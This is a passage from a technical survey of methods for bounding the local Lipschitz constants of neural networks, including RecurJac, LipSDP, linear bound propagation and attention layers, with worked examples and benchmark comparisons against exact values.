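Fast-Lip, the method of Weng and colleagues, carries out step 3 with intervals. It starts from the output weight matrix, whose entries are known, and works back towards the input. Let Yⱼᵣ be the rate at which output j changes with the output of neuron r in some hidden layer, sᵣ the slope of that neuron, and Wᵣₖ its weight on value k from the layer before. One step back gives the entries

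Σᵣ Yⱼᵣ sᵣ Wᵣₖ.

For the last hidden layer, Yⱼᵣ is just a weight. The upper bound uses the largest slope wherever Yⱼᵣ Wᵣₖ is positive and the smallest wherever it is negative, and the lower bound does the opposite. These bounds would be the exact limits of each entry if the slopes could vary independently.

From the next layer back, Yⱼᵣ is itself uncertain, and Fast-Lip computes only an interval for it. Its values for different neurons r depend on the same slopes in later layers, but the method treats them as unrelated. The error grows with depth, and according to Zhang and colleagues, Fast-Lip gives useful robustness guarantees only for networks with fewer than four layers.

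Their own algorithm, RecurJac, avoids part of this loss. If Yⱼᵣ can't be negative, we know which slope sᵣ makes its term largest, even without knowing the value of Yⱼᵣ. The algorithm fixes that slope and merges the weight matrices on either side of the neuron. This leaves the Jacobian of a network with one fewer hidden layer, and the algorithm repeats the procedure on it. It falls back on the interval only where Yⱼᵣ might have either sign.

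The larger of two hidden values makes a good test case. Let g₁ = ReLU(x₁) and g₂ = ReLU(x₂) on the box [−1, 1]², and let

f(x) = ReLU(g₁ − g₂) + ReLU(g₂),

which equals max(g₁, g₂). The last neuron is always on, because g₂ is never negative. If the neuron that receives g₁ − g₂ has slope d, the output changes at rate d with g₁ and at rate 1 − d with g₂. The gradient is therefore

(d·s₁, (1 − d)·s₂),

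where all three slopes range over [0, 1]. Each entry can reach 1, so Fast-Lip's bound in the ∞-norm is 2. But neither d nor 1 − d is ever negative, so the sum of the entries is largest when s₁ = s₂ = 1, and then it is d + (1 − d) = 1. RecurJac finds this value, which is exact.

The example relies on a step that Zhang and colleagues add for the ∞-norm. In each row, they add the entries whose signs are known and then bound the sum, instead of bounding each entry and adding the results. Each entry of unknown sign still contributes its own maximum. For other p-norms, they use the matrix M.

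The recursion takes at most L times as much computation as Fast-Lip, where L is the depth of the network, and it works for any activation whose slope stays between 0 and some constant. It must be run separately for each output because the best slopes depend on the output. Transposing the Jacobian and starting from the input side usually gives slightly tighter bounds but requires a run for each input. For a ten-layer image classifier, the ordinary version took about 10 seconds, while one of the two versions that start from the input side took an hour and the other took five hours.

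### Sloping bounds instead of flat ones

When an entry may have either sign, RecurJac keeps only that entry's interval. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) keeps more information by applying linear bound propagation to the Jacobian itself.

The method starts from the network's computation graph, which leads from the input to the pre-activations and the output. It adds a backward graph that starts from the output weights, multiplies by slopes and weights in turn, and ends with the ∞→∞ norm of the Jacobian. The norm is then the output of an ordinary but larger computation. To bound it, the method moves through the backward graph from the norm to the output weights, replacing the only two types of nonlinear operation with straight lines.

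On an interval from L to U, the graph of the absolute value lies on or below the straight line between its endpoints. For a Jacobian entry t between −1 and 2, this gives |t| ≤ (t + 4)/3, whereas a flat bound would give |t| ≤ 2. If the sign of t is known, the line coincides with the absolute value, so the bound is exact.

The other operation multiplies a Jacobian entry Y by an undecided slope s. Suppose that Y lies between L < 0 and U > 0. As s runs from 0 to 1, the product sY takes every value between 0 and Y. So it is at most max(Y, 0), which is ReLU(Y), and at least min(Y, 0). Straight lines over these two curves give

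(L·U − L·Y)/(U − L) ≤ sY ≤ U·(Y − L)/(U − L).

The upper line above is the tightest straight-line upper bound at every point between L and U. A valid line must be at least 0 at Y = L, because s may be 0, and at least U at Y = U, because s may be 1. The upper line meets both conditions with equality, so any other valid line lies above it in between. The same argument works for the lower line. RecurJac uses the flat bounds L ≤ sY ≤ U in this case. Shi and colleagues prove that their method reduces to RecurJac if these bounds replace the sloping lines.

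A one-input network makes the difference visible. Let w = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 2) for x between −1 and 1, and let

f(x) = ReLU(w + 1.5) − ReLU(w + 1.75).

The neuron that receives x + 2 is always on, and the other three are undecided. Write s for the slope of the neuron that receives x, and e for the difference between the slopes of the last two neurons. The derivative of f is s·e − e, where e lies between −1 and 1. Flat bounds limit each term to 1 in absolute value, so they bound the derivative by 2. The sloping line gives s·e ≤ (e + 1)/2, so the derivative is at most (1 − e)/2, which is at most 1. The lower line similarly shows that the derivative is at least −1. The exact constant is 1, since f has slope 1 between x = −0.5 and x = −0.25. The sloping line gives a tighter bound than the flat ones because it keeps e, which partly cancels the −e term.

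For the main example, linear bounds on the whole box do no better than intervals. The entry d₁ − d₂ can have either sign, and over an interval from −1 to 1 the line above the absolute value is flat at height 1. The bound is 1 + (d₁ + d₂), which reaches 3. Splitting on the first neuron changes this:

| Part of the box | Rows of the Jacobian | Interval bound | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole box | (d₁ − d₂, d₁ + d₂) and (d₁ + d₂, d₁ − d₂) | 3 | 3 |
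| First neuron off | (−d₂, d₂) and (d₂, −d₂) | 2 | 2 |
| First neuron on | (1 − d₂, 1 + d₂) and (1 + d₂, 1 − d₂) | 3 | 2 |

With the first neuron on, no entry is ever negative. The absolute values drop out, and each row adds up to 2 whatever d₂ is. The interval method takes 1 from one entry, at d₂ = 0, and 2 from the other, at d₂ = 1. One split is therefore enough for the linear method to reach the exact constant, and intervals need a second. (RecurJac's special step for the ∞-norm also gives 2 here, since all signs are known.)

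Shi and colleagues use such splits in a branch-and-bound search. They split the neuron with the largest area between its upper and lower lines, weighted by its effect on the final bound. Each split fixes one neuron and leaves the limits on the others unchanged, so the search may retain combinations of neuron states that no input produces. This probably explains why, in one of their tests, the search returned 12.36 when the exact constant was 12.32, even though it ended well before its time limit.

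The method also works with other activations whose slope ranges are known, and it handles convolutional layers directly. It is designed for the ∞-norm, and Shi and colleagues warn that its bounds may be much looser in the 2-norm. They also warn that it cannot yet handle networks with tens of convolutional layers.

Another way to keep entries linked is to replace the box with a zonotope, the image of a cube under an affine map, such as the square standing on its corner in the example. Jordan and Dimakis, working on generative models, use a zonotope to enclose the possible products of the transposed Jacobian with output vectors. Multiplying a zonotope by a weight matrix gives exactly another zonotope, so errors enter only at the activations, while intervals also add errors at the weight matrices. However, the last step, finding the largest 1-norm in the zonotope, is NP-hard in general. Checking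 all four corners of the example's square gives the exact value, 2. The fast linear-programming relaxation that Jordan and Dimakis propose bounds the absolute values above and below by lines and gives 3 again.

### Semidefinite bounds for the 2-norm

Another family of methods compares two inputs directly, without forming the Jacobian. It uses only the fact that each activation's output changes by between 0 and 1 times the change in its input. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced this approach as LipSDP.

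Take a network with one hidden layer and two inputs that differ by u. Let Δzᵢ be the resulting change in the input of neuron i, so that Δz = W₁u, and let Δhᵢ be the change in its output. Since Δhᵢ lies between 0 and Δzᵢ,

Δhᵢ (Δzᵢ − Δhᵢ) ≥ 0.

Now look for a number ρ and weights tᵢ ≥ 0 for which

ρ‖u‖₂² − ‖W₂Δh‖₂² ≥ 2 Σᵢ tᵢ Δhᵢ (Δzᵢ − Δhᵢ)

holds for all vectors u and Δh, including those that the network can't produce. For changes that it can produce, the right-hand side is at least 0. The output change W₂Δh then has 2-norm at most √ρ·‖u‖₂, so √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

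The difference between the two sides is a quadratic expression in u and Δh. It is nonnegative for all u and Δh exactly when a certain symmetric matrix, whose entries depend linearly on ρ and the tᵢ, has no negative eigenvalue. Minimizing ρ under this condition is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers handle. For deeper networks, the sum runs over the neurons of all layers.

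On the example's box, we can leave out the third neuron and solve the problem by hand. Here Δz₁ = u₁ + u₂ and Δz₂ = u₁ − u₂, so ‖u‖₂² is half of Δz₁² + Δz₂², and the squared output change is 2Δh₁² + 2Δh₂². With ρ = 4 and t₁ = t₂ = 2, the left-hand side minus the right-hand side comes to

2(Δz₁ − Δh₁)² + 2(Δz₂ − Δh₂)²,

which is never negative. The bound is √4 = 2. This is exact, because the Jacobian in the right-hand triangle, with rows (0, 2) and (2, 0), also has 2-norm 2. The entrywise matrix M has 2-norm 3. The semidefinite method needs no split here because it never separates the entries of the Jacobian. Nor does it follow a path between the two inputs, so the region need not be convex.

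LipSDP itself ignores the region. For the whole example network, the weights 3.41, 3.41 and 6.83 give a bound of 2 + √2, or about 3.41. This equals the 2-norm of the steepest piece in the plane, so it is the exact global constant, while the layer-product bound in the 2-norm is 4.24. On larger networks one can't expect LipSDP to be exact. Converting its result to the ∞-norm also multiplies the bound by √d for d inputs.

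One version of LipSDP is unsound. Fazlyab and colleagues also attach weights to pairs of neurons, on the assumption that

(Δhᵢ − Δhⱼ)(Δzᵢ − Δzⱼ) ≥ (Δhᵢ − Δhⱼ)².

This can fail when one neuron is off and the other on. In the network ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1), both neurons' inputs always change by the same amount. The assumed inequality would force their outputs to change by the same amount too, so any positive number passes as a bound in the program, even though the network has slope 1 between −1 and 1. Fazlyab and colleagues report that this version almost matches a lower bound on the constant, but that is therefore no evidence that it is tight. The method is valid with one weight per neuron or one per layer.

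The semidefinite condition involves a matrix with a row for every input and hidden neuron, which limits the size of network a solver can handle. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses the many zeros in this matrix to split the condition into equivalent smaller ones, with no loss of accuracy. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes methods based on LipSDP as scaling much less well than the layer-product bound.

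### Bringing the region into the semidefinite bound

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, give every neuron its own slope limits α and β, which hold over the region of interest. The condition for a neuron becomes

(Δh − αΔz)(βΔz − Δh) ≥ 0.

They prove that narrower limits never make the optimal bound of the full semidefinite program worse. To find the limits, they need the range of each neuron's input, and a Lipschitz bound supplies it. The algorithm therefore alternates between the two. For a region that is a 2-norm ball, it does the following at each hidden layer:

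1. Bound the rate at which each neuron's input changes with the network's input. In the first layer, this is the 2-norm of the neuron's row of weights.
2. Run the network at the centre of the ball. Each neuron's input differs from its value there by at most the radius times the rate from step 1.
3. Read off the smallest and largest slope of the activation on that range.
4. Choose the weights t for the layer, and update a matrix that passes the information from all layers so far to the next one.

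Each step involves only neighbouring layers, so the amount of computation grows linearly with depth. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* notes that the original LipSDP runs in polynomial time, so Xu and Sivaranjani overstate its growth when they describe it as exponential in depth. Large instances are still impractical, though. Going layer by layer means the algorithm chooses each layer's weights before processing most of the later layers, so it may miss the best combination.

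The smallest ball that contains the example's box is centred at the origin and has radius √2. The third neuron's weight row has 2-norm 1, so its input lies within 1.41 of −2. The input therefore stays negative, and both of the neuron's slope limits are 0. The first two neurons have inputs between −2 and 2, so their slope limits remain 0 and 1.

The final bound depends on how the algorithm chooses the weights. The most accurate variant solves a small semidefinite program for each layer, with one weight per neuron. A neuron with a fixed slope can have an arbitrarily large weight, so the bound approaches 2 as the third neuron's weight grows. The fastest variant computes a single weight per layer from a formula, without a solver. The third neuron must then have the same weight as the others, which isn't enough to cancel its effect, so the bound is 2.83.

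A ball suits input changes measured in the 2-norm. If the region is a box and the network has many inputs, the ball enclosing the box is much larger than the box itself. Interval arithmetic on the box gives first-layer ranges that are never wider than those from the ball, and often far narrower.

The methods differ in the norms and activations they accept, and in cost. The last column gives their bounds for the example's box.

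| Method | Norm | Activations | Cost | Bound on the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer product | any | any with bounded slope | one matrix norm per layer | 8 |
| Fast-Lip | any p-norm | ReLU and leaky ReLU | one backward pass with intervals | 3 |
| RecurJac | any p-norm | slope between 0 and a constant | at most depth times Fast-Lip | 3 |
| Shi and colleagues | ∞-norm | ReLU and others with known slope ranges | seconds to minutes for four to six layers | 3, or 2 after one split |
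| LipSDP | 2-norm | known slope limits | one large semidefinite program | 3.41 |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local | 2-norm | known slope limits for each neuron | linear in depth | 2 to 2.83, depending on the variant |

The first four values are for the ∞-norm and the last two are for the 2-norm. The exact constant on the box is 2 in both norms.

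## How is the bound computed for smooth activations and attention?

A network with smooth activations such as tanh has no affine pieces, and its Jacobian varies continuously with the input, so a finite list of matrices may not include the Jacobian with the largest norm. The interval methods for ReLU networks still work, because they need only a lower and an upper limit on each neuron's slope.

### From input ranges to slope ranges

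The slope of tanh at t is 1 − tanh²(t), which is at most 1. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), has a slope of at most 1/4. Luo and colleagues point out that an earlier paper gave the sigmoid's maximum slope as 1. In a layer-product bound, that mistake multiplies the bound by an extra factor of 4 for every hidden layer.

Both slopes are largest at 0 and fall towards zero on either side. If a neuron's input lies between l and u, its slope is therefore largest at the point of that interval nearest 0 and smallest at the endpoint farthest from 0. A tanh neuron with inputs between 1 and 2 has slopes between 0.07 and 0.42.

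Now replace ReLU by tanh in the example network and keep the box [−1, 1]². The first two neurons receive inputs between −2 and 2, so their slopes s₁ and s₂ lie between 0.07 and 1. The third receives inputs between −3 and −1, and its slope s₃ lies between 0.01 and 0.42. With ReLU this neuron was off throughout the box and dropped out of the Jacobian, but a tanh neuron never has a slope of exactly 0. The Jacobian has the rows

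(s₁ − s₂ + 2s₃, s₁ + s₂) and (s₁ + s₂, s₁ − s₂).

This network is small enough to solve by hand. The absolute values in the first row sum to the larger of 2s₁ + 2s₃ and 2s₂ − 2s₃, and those in the second row sum to at most 2. At the corner (1, −1), s₁ and s₃ both reach their largest values, 1 and 0.42. The exact constant in the ∞-norm is therefore 2.84.

### Enclosing the Jacobian on a box

Gründler and colleagues bound the Jacobian entry by entry, as Fast-Lip does, but for any differentiable activation whose values and slopes can be enclosed in intervals. Interval arithmetic on the box bounds each neuron's input and therefore its slope. A backward pass with these slope intervals then gives an interval for every Jacobian entry. Taking the maximum absolute value in each interval and summing these along each row gives row sums, the largest of which bounds the local Lipschitz constant in the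 ∞-norm. On the example's box, the entries of the first row are at most 1.77 and 2 in absolute value, so the bound is 3.77. As with ReLU, the two entries cannot reach their limits at the same input, because the first reaches its limit only when s₂ is small and the second only when s₂ is large.

Splitting the box reduces this error, since s₂ varies less on a smaller box. The bound for the whole region is the largest of the bounds for the parts.

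| Number of equal boxes | Largest bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.77 |
| 4 | 3.77 |
| 16 | 3.45 |
| 64 | 3.01 |
| Exact constant | 2.84 |

The bound converges to the exact constant as the boxes shrink. Gründler and colleagues prove that the intervals for the Jacobian's entries narrow as the box shrinks, and that for tanh their width is at most proportional to the box's side. If the network has d inputs and every interval on a box has width at most w, the bound exceeds the true norm at each point of that box by at most d·w.

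Branch and bound can drop 11 of the 16 boxes without splitting them, because their bounds are below 2.84, the norm of the Jacobian at (1, −1). Gründler and colleagues want an integral, to which every box contributes, so in each round they instead refine the boxes with the largest errors, taking just enough to account for a chosen share θ of the total error. If refining a box cuts its error to a fraction ρ, the total error falls to at most 1 − θ(1 − ρ) of its previous value. With θ and ρ both 1/2, it falls by at least a quarter in each round.

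They tested the method on tanh networks with one or two inputs and either three hidden layers of 32 neurons or one layer of 200. They trained 100 networks of each shape to reproduce a narrow peak. The initial gap between the upper and lower bounds was about ten times as large for the deeper shape, and the gap then shrank at a steady rate for both.

### Bounds that slope with the input

Intervals don't record where in the box a slope is large. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) keeps some of this information by enclosing each Jacobian entry between two linear functions of the input. A control barrier function assigns a number to every state of a machine, and the states with non-negative values must form a safe set that the machine can always be kept in. Verifying that a neural network is a control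 barrier function means proving an inequality about its gradient at every state in the set.

For each neuron, two parallel lines bound the slope of the activation function from above and below. For inputs from 1 to 2, the slope of tanh falls from 0.42 to 0.07 along a curve that bends upwards, so it lies on or below the straight line joining its endpoints. A parallel line 0.065 lower touches the curve from below. At any given input, these lines confine the slope to a range of 0.065, whereas constant bounds of 0.07 and 0.42 leave a range of 0.35.

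The chain rule then multiplies the layers' Jacobians, and a product of two linear functions is no longer linear. The remedy is the McCormick relaxation. If a ≥ a₀ and b ≥ b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) ≥ 0, and so

ab ≥ a₀b + b₀a − a₀b₀.

The right-hand side is linear in a and b. The upper limits of a and b give a second linear lower bound on ab, and Vertovec and colleagues average the two. Upper bounds on ab follow in the same way.

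They divide the state space into simplices (triangles, in two dimensions) and split those where the bounds are too loose to be conclusive. On one benchmark, their method verified a tanh network with two layers of 64 neurons in 1.7 seconds, while dReal, a solver that works with the exact nonlinear formulas, took 635 seconds. They also verified a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons in 145 seconds, while dReal ran out of time on it. The hardest benchmark took 36 minutes and three million simplices.

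These times are for the barrier condition, but the same bounds would give a Lipschitz constant. Their upper bound on a row's absolute sum is convex in the input, so its maximum over a simplex is at a corner. For an undecided ReLU neuron, the two lines are flat, at heights 0 and 1, so the method improves little on interval bounds.

### Checking a grid of points

If we know how fast the Jacobian can change, we can bound its norm from its values at finitely many points. Suppose that

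‖J(x) − J(z)‖ ≤ β‖x − z‖

for all x and z in a convex region, and that every point of the region is within distance r of some grid point. By the triangle inequality, the norm at x is at most the norm at the nearest grid point plus βr. The Lipschitz constant therefore lies between the largest norm on the grid and that value plus βr.

The number β bounds second derivatives. The slope of tanh changes at a rate of at most 0.77. In the tanh version of the example, a step of ∞-norm ε changes the inputs of the first two neurons by at most 2ε and the input of the third by at most ε. The first row of the Jacobian then changes by at most 2 · 0.77 · 2ε + 2 · 0.77 · ε = 4.62ε, so β = 4.62.

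A small Lipschitz constant does not imply a small β. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, uses an activation that sorts pairs of values, with its kink rounded off over a width δ. Its Lipschitz constant is 1 for every δ, but the rate at which its Jacobian changes grows like 1/δ. For n weight matrices of 2-norm at most 1, Younger's formula reduces to

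β ≤ √2 (n − 1)/δ.

With four matrices and the paper's δ of 0.05, this is about 85, although the whole network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. As δ shrinks to 0, the kink returns and the bound on β becomes infinite. This is also why the grid argument fails for ReLU networks, whose Jacobian jumps from one linear piece to the next.

The number of points in a grid grows exponentially with the number of inputs. To find the constant of the tanh example to within 0.1, r must be at most 0.1/4.62, or about 0.022. That requires 47 points along each side of the box, or 47² = 2,209 in total. With the same β, ten inputs would require 47¹⁰ points, about 5 × 10¹⁶, and for 784 inputs the number of points has more than 1,300 digits. Subdividing boxes also leads to exponential growth, because halving a box along each of its d axes produces 2ᵈ parts.

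For a very small region, a single grid point may be enough. If the region is a ball of radius ε, the network's Lipschitz constant there is at most the Jacobian's norm at the centre plus βε, whatever the number of inputs. With β = 4.62 and ε = 0.01, βε is less than 0.05.

### Why attention needs a bounded region

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that every feedforward network built from standard layers has a finite global Lipschitz constant unless it contains attention. A transformer, the architecture of current language models, uses self-attention to combine the vectors (tokens) that represent a text. Self-attention multiplies every token by a value matrix, and each output is a weighted average of the results. The weights for token i are the softmax of the dot products of its "query" with every token's "key", where queries and keys are linear functions of the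 tokens.

Two tokens that are single numbers are enough to show the problem. Let query, key and value all equal the token itself. The first output is

y₁ = p·x₁ + (1 − p)·x₂, with p = 1/(1 + exp(x₁x₂ − x₁²)),

and its derivative with respect to x₁ is

p + (x₁ − x₂) · p(1 − p) · (2x₁ − x₂).

At the point (0, t), both scores are 0 and p is 1/2, so the derivative is 1/2 + t²/4. It is 1.5 at t = 2 and 2,500.5 at t = 100. It grows without limit as t increases, so there is no global Lipschitz constant.

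The term t²/4 is the variance of the two numbers 0 and t. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves the general result this way, for every p-norm and any number of tokens. A token at zero attends equally to all the others. A small change in that token shifts the weights towards some of the others, which moves the average more when the tokens are further apart.

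On the box [−R, R]², bounding each factor of the derivatives separately shows that the Lipschitz constant is at most 1 + 2R² in the ∞-norm. The Jacobian at (0, R) shows that it is at least 1 + R²/4. The constant therefore grows as R², so a bound for attention means little without the value of R.

Another option is to change the attention operation. Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key, and use the same weight matrix for both. The resulting layer has a global Lipschitz constant that, for n tokens, grows at most like log n in the ∞-norm and √n·log n in the 2-norm. In *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) design whole transformers that are Lipschitz by construction, and prove that they can still approximate any function in a suitable Lipschitz-constrained class.

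### Softmax is not the cause

The softmax inside attention has a global constant of only 1/2. If softmax returns the probabilities s₁, …, sₙ, its Jacobian has the entries sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) on the diagonal and −sᵢsⱼ elsewhere. The absolute values in row i add up to

sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) + sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) = 2sᵢ(1 − sᵢ),

which is at most 1/2. The matrix is symmetric, so the same holds for its columns. Nair extends the bound to every other p-norm with an inequality that limits a matrix's p→p norm by its 1→1 and ∞→∞ norms. In those two norms, softmax reaches 1/2 at any input that gives one entry a probability of exactly 1/2.

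Attention is steep because its scores are products of tokens, so they change faster when the tokens are larger. The attention weights then multiply the tokens again.

Softmax is also much less sensitive when one probability dominates. If the largest is 0.99, the row sum gives a norm of about 0.02. A bound for attention can therefore be much smaller if it uses the actual attention weights.

### Local bounds for self-attention

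Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that if every token has length at most R, self-attention's Lipschitz constant in the 2-norm is at most C√n, where n is the number of tokens and C depends on the weights and on R. The square root arises because all n tokens can attend to the same one. Moving that token by ε then moves all n outputs by about the same amount, so the combined change has a 2-norm about √n times that of a single output's change. They also show that, for sequences that are not too long, no bound can grow more slowly with n. For very long sequences, a different bound is tighter, which doesn't depend on n but grows exponentially with R².

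The limit R is a realistic assumption because transformers normalize their tokens before attention. One common method divides each token by its length and rescales each coordinate by a learned factor. The normalized tokens lie on the surface of an ellipsoid. This surface is not convex, so a Jacobian bound has to cover a ball that contains it. Castin and colleagues state the Jacobian formula for any open connected set. The slit ring is a counterexample, but the formula holds on balls because they are convex. A bound for the whole layer must also include the normalization, which is steep for short tokens. PyTorch adds 0.00001 under the square root by default, which still allows a slope of up to 316.

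Castin and colleagues found that on real text, the Jacobian norm of attention layers in the language models BERT and GPT-2 grew more slowly, roughly like the fourth root of n. They could also construct inputs to the same layers for which it grew like √n, so the fourth root can't replace √n in a guarantee.

*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) bounds the Jacobian's 2-norm at a given input using the attention weights at that input. This bound can grow in proportion to n, which is worse than √n for long sequences. But for a large image transformer with 196 tokens, it was tighter than earlier bounds in every layer and attention head across 5,000 images. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) gives an exact formula for a local ∞→1 norm that also depends on the attention weights, and extends it to complete transformer layers. Its values can't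 be compared directly with the others because its norm is different. Both results hold only at single inputs, so neither gives a guarantee for a region.

### Language models and discrete tokens

*Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) uses the √n result to argue, layer by layer, that a whole language model is Lipschitz in its word embeddings, the vectors that stand for the words. Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on bounded inputs, and so do normalization and the feedforward blocks. If a block has constant L, adding its output to its input, as transformers do, gives a constant of at most 1 + L.

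That constant is finite but too large to be useful. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers and reads up to 1,024 tokens. If each layer contributed a factor of √1024 = 32 and all other factors were 1, the product would be 32¹², about 10¹⁸. Even if each layer's factor were only the fourth root of 1,024, the growth rate observed on ordinary text, the product would be about a billion.

Text inputs add a further difficulty because words, unlike pixels, can't change by tiny amounts. Replacing a word moves its embedding a fixed distance, so a guarantee for a smaller distance covers no change of wording. To cover a substitution, the region must contain the segment between the two embeddings, and most points on that segment correspond to no text. If the network's output changes quickly at those points, the bound increases even though no real input reaches them.

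A Jacobian can only be used to compare inputs of the same length, so it doesn't cover inserting or deleting a word, which changes the number of tokens. *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020) avoids this limit by treating a text as a distribution of tokens and measuring the Wasserstein distance between texts, which is how far one distribution must be moved to match the other.

For a single substitution, one can run the model on every alternative, which is about a million cases for a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000. Two substitutions give almost 5 × 10¹¹ cases, so a Lipschitz bound would be most useful when several words may change at once. The bound then also has to cover a larger distance.

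## How close do computed bounds come to the true constant?

On small networks, an exact algorithm can compute the Lipschitz constant, and the best upper bounds come within a few per cent of it. For image classifiers with thousands of neurons, nobody knows the constant, so the exact error of an upper bound is also unknown. On these larger networks, sampled gradients give a lower bound, and the constant lies between the two bounds.

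### The first comparison with exact values

In 2020, Jordan and Dimakis used their exact algorithm LipMIP to check seven other methods. They trained 20 networks to tell 1s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 28 by 28 pixels. Each network had three hidden layers of 20 neurons. For each network, they chose 20 random centres and let every pixel vary by up to 0.1, measuring input changes in the ∞-norm. A second test used networks with ten inputs, trained on synthetic data, and a region covering the data's whole range.

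The table gives the average error relative to the exact constant, so +213% means a value 3.13 times as large as the constant. The times are for MNIST.

| Method | Type of value | Error on MNIST | Time | Error on synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP | exact | 0% | 69 s | 0% |
| LipMIP's linear-programming relaxation | upper bound | +39% | 0.2 s | +362% |
| Fast-Lip | upper bound | +63% | 0.002 s | +388% |
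| LipSDP | meant as an upper bound | +114% | 21 s | +39% |
| SeqLip | estimate | +120% | 0.02 s | +99% |
| Layer product | upper bound | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% |
| CLEVER | estimate | −37% | 21 s | +28% |
| Largest of 1,000 sampled gradients | lower bound | −42% | 0.3 s | −33% |

The linear-programming relaxation and Fast-Lip, which both use the region, gave the tightest upper bounds on MNIST. On the synthetic data, their bounds were almost five times too large, and LipSDP, which ignores the region, came much closer. The reversal probably has two causes. The synthetic region is large, so it leaves more neurons undecided. LipSDP also works in the 2-norm, and converting its result to the ∞-norm multiplies it by 28 for MNIST but only by 3.2 for the synthetic data, which has ten inputs.

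Stopping LipMIP early saved little time in these tests unless a rough bound was enough. On random networks with two hidden layers of 16 neurons, LipMIP took 133 seconds on average to reach a bound 92% too large and 356 seconds to reach one 9% too large. It finished after 363 seconds.

### Larger networks without exact values

Two years later, Shi and colleagues tested their linear bounds on networks of increasing depth, again in the ∞-norm. On the four-layer network with 16 inputs, LipMIP took 382 seconds to find the exact constant, 12.32. The linear bounds with branch and bound gave 12.36 in 16 seconds, while RecurJac gave 13.95 and the layer product 37.0.

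At eight layers, LipMIP's upper bound was still 18,938 after 1,000 seconds. RecurJac's bound was 195, worse than the layer product of 181, because its interval errors had grown so much with depth that using the region no longer helped. The linear bounds gave 30.3.

Shi and colleagues then tested image classifiers, averaging the bounds over regions around 100 test images. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. The MNIST perceptron is an ordinary feedforward network with 20 neurons in each hidden layer, and the other networks are convolutional.

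| Network | Layer product | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, perceptron | 3,257 | 1,091 | 397 |
| MNIST, 2 convolutional layers | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,459 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 convolutional layers | 1,707,253 | 79,275 | 18,638 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers | 365,293,440 | 12,502,332 | 1,049,448 |
| TinyImageNet, 2 convolutional layers | 1,512,185 | 24,032 | 4,557 |
| TinyImageNet, 4 convolutional layers | 87,148,664 | 714,189 | 25,096 |

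Since 25,096 is a valid upper bound, the layer product for the larger TinyImageNet network is at least 3,400 times too large. The table doesn't show how close 25,096 is to the true constant. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a bound of 25,096 allows an output to change by up to 98 when every pixel changes by one grey level (1/255).

Branch and bound can show that an initial bound was loose. On the MNIST perceptron, about 50 seconds of computation lowered the average bound from 688 to 397, so the first value was at least 73% too large. On the MNIST network with convolutional layers, a minute of splitting lowered the bound only from 5,473 to 5,459. This small drop doesn't mean the bound was nearly exact, because the network has almost 9,000 neurons and the search can split on only a small fraction of them in a minute.

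LipMIP performed poorly on networks of this size. After two minutes on the perceptron, its upper bound was 14,219, more than four times the layer product, and it returned no bound for the convolutional network.

### Exact constants on tabular data

Newer exact algorithms make it possible to test LipSDP in its own norm. *ExLipBaB* (February 2026) measures global constants in the 2-norm for small networks trained on tabular data on abalone, wine quality and bicycle hire. Some of the networks use ReLU and others use MaxMin, which sorts the neurons' values in pairs.

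| Network | Hidden neurons | Layer product | LipSDP | Exact | Time for exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, ReLU | 16, 16 | 14.27 | 11.22 | 11.21 | 21 s |
| Abalone, MaxMin | 16, 16 | 10.41 | 8.827 | 4.487 | 6 min |
| Wine, ReLU | 12, 12 | 5.86 | 1.84 | 1.74 | 37 s |
| Wine, MaxMin | 12, 12 | 3.78 | 2.87 | 2.79 | 2 s |
| Wine, MaxMin | 24, 24 | 6.10 | 4.70 | 4.23 | 6 min |
| Bicycle hire, ReLU | 20, 16, 8 | 30,848 | 5,895 | 10,802 | 11 hours |

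LipSDP's bound is 3% to 11% above the exact constant for the three wine networks, but almost twice the exact constant for the abalone network with MaxMin. The two abalone networks have the same shape and training data, so a small error on one network doesn't imply a small error on another.

The time needed to compute an exact value is just as hard to predict. The computation took six minutes for the larger wine network with MaxMin, but had not finished after 12 hours for the ReLU network of the same shape.

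Interval arithmetic on the Jacobian entries gives a loose bound when the region is the whole input space, because every neuron is undecided. For the larger wine network with MaxMin, the bound is 25.3, while the layer product gives 6.10.

The same paper tests networks trained on examples of the absolute value function, which has Lipschitz constant 1. Over 20 runs with ReLU, the networks' exact constants averaged 1.15, so the learned functions were about as steep as the true one. The layer products averaged 3.12, overestimating the networks' sensitivity by a factor of almost three.

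### Upper bounds that are too small

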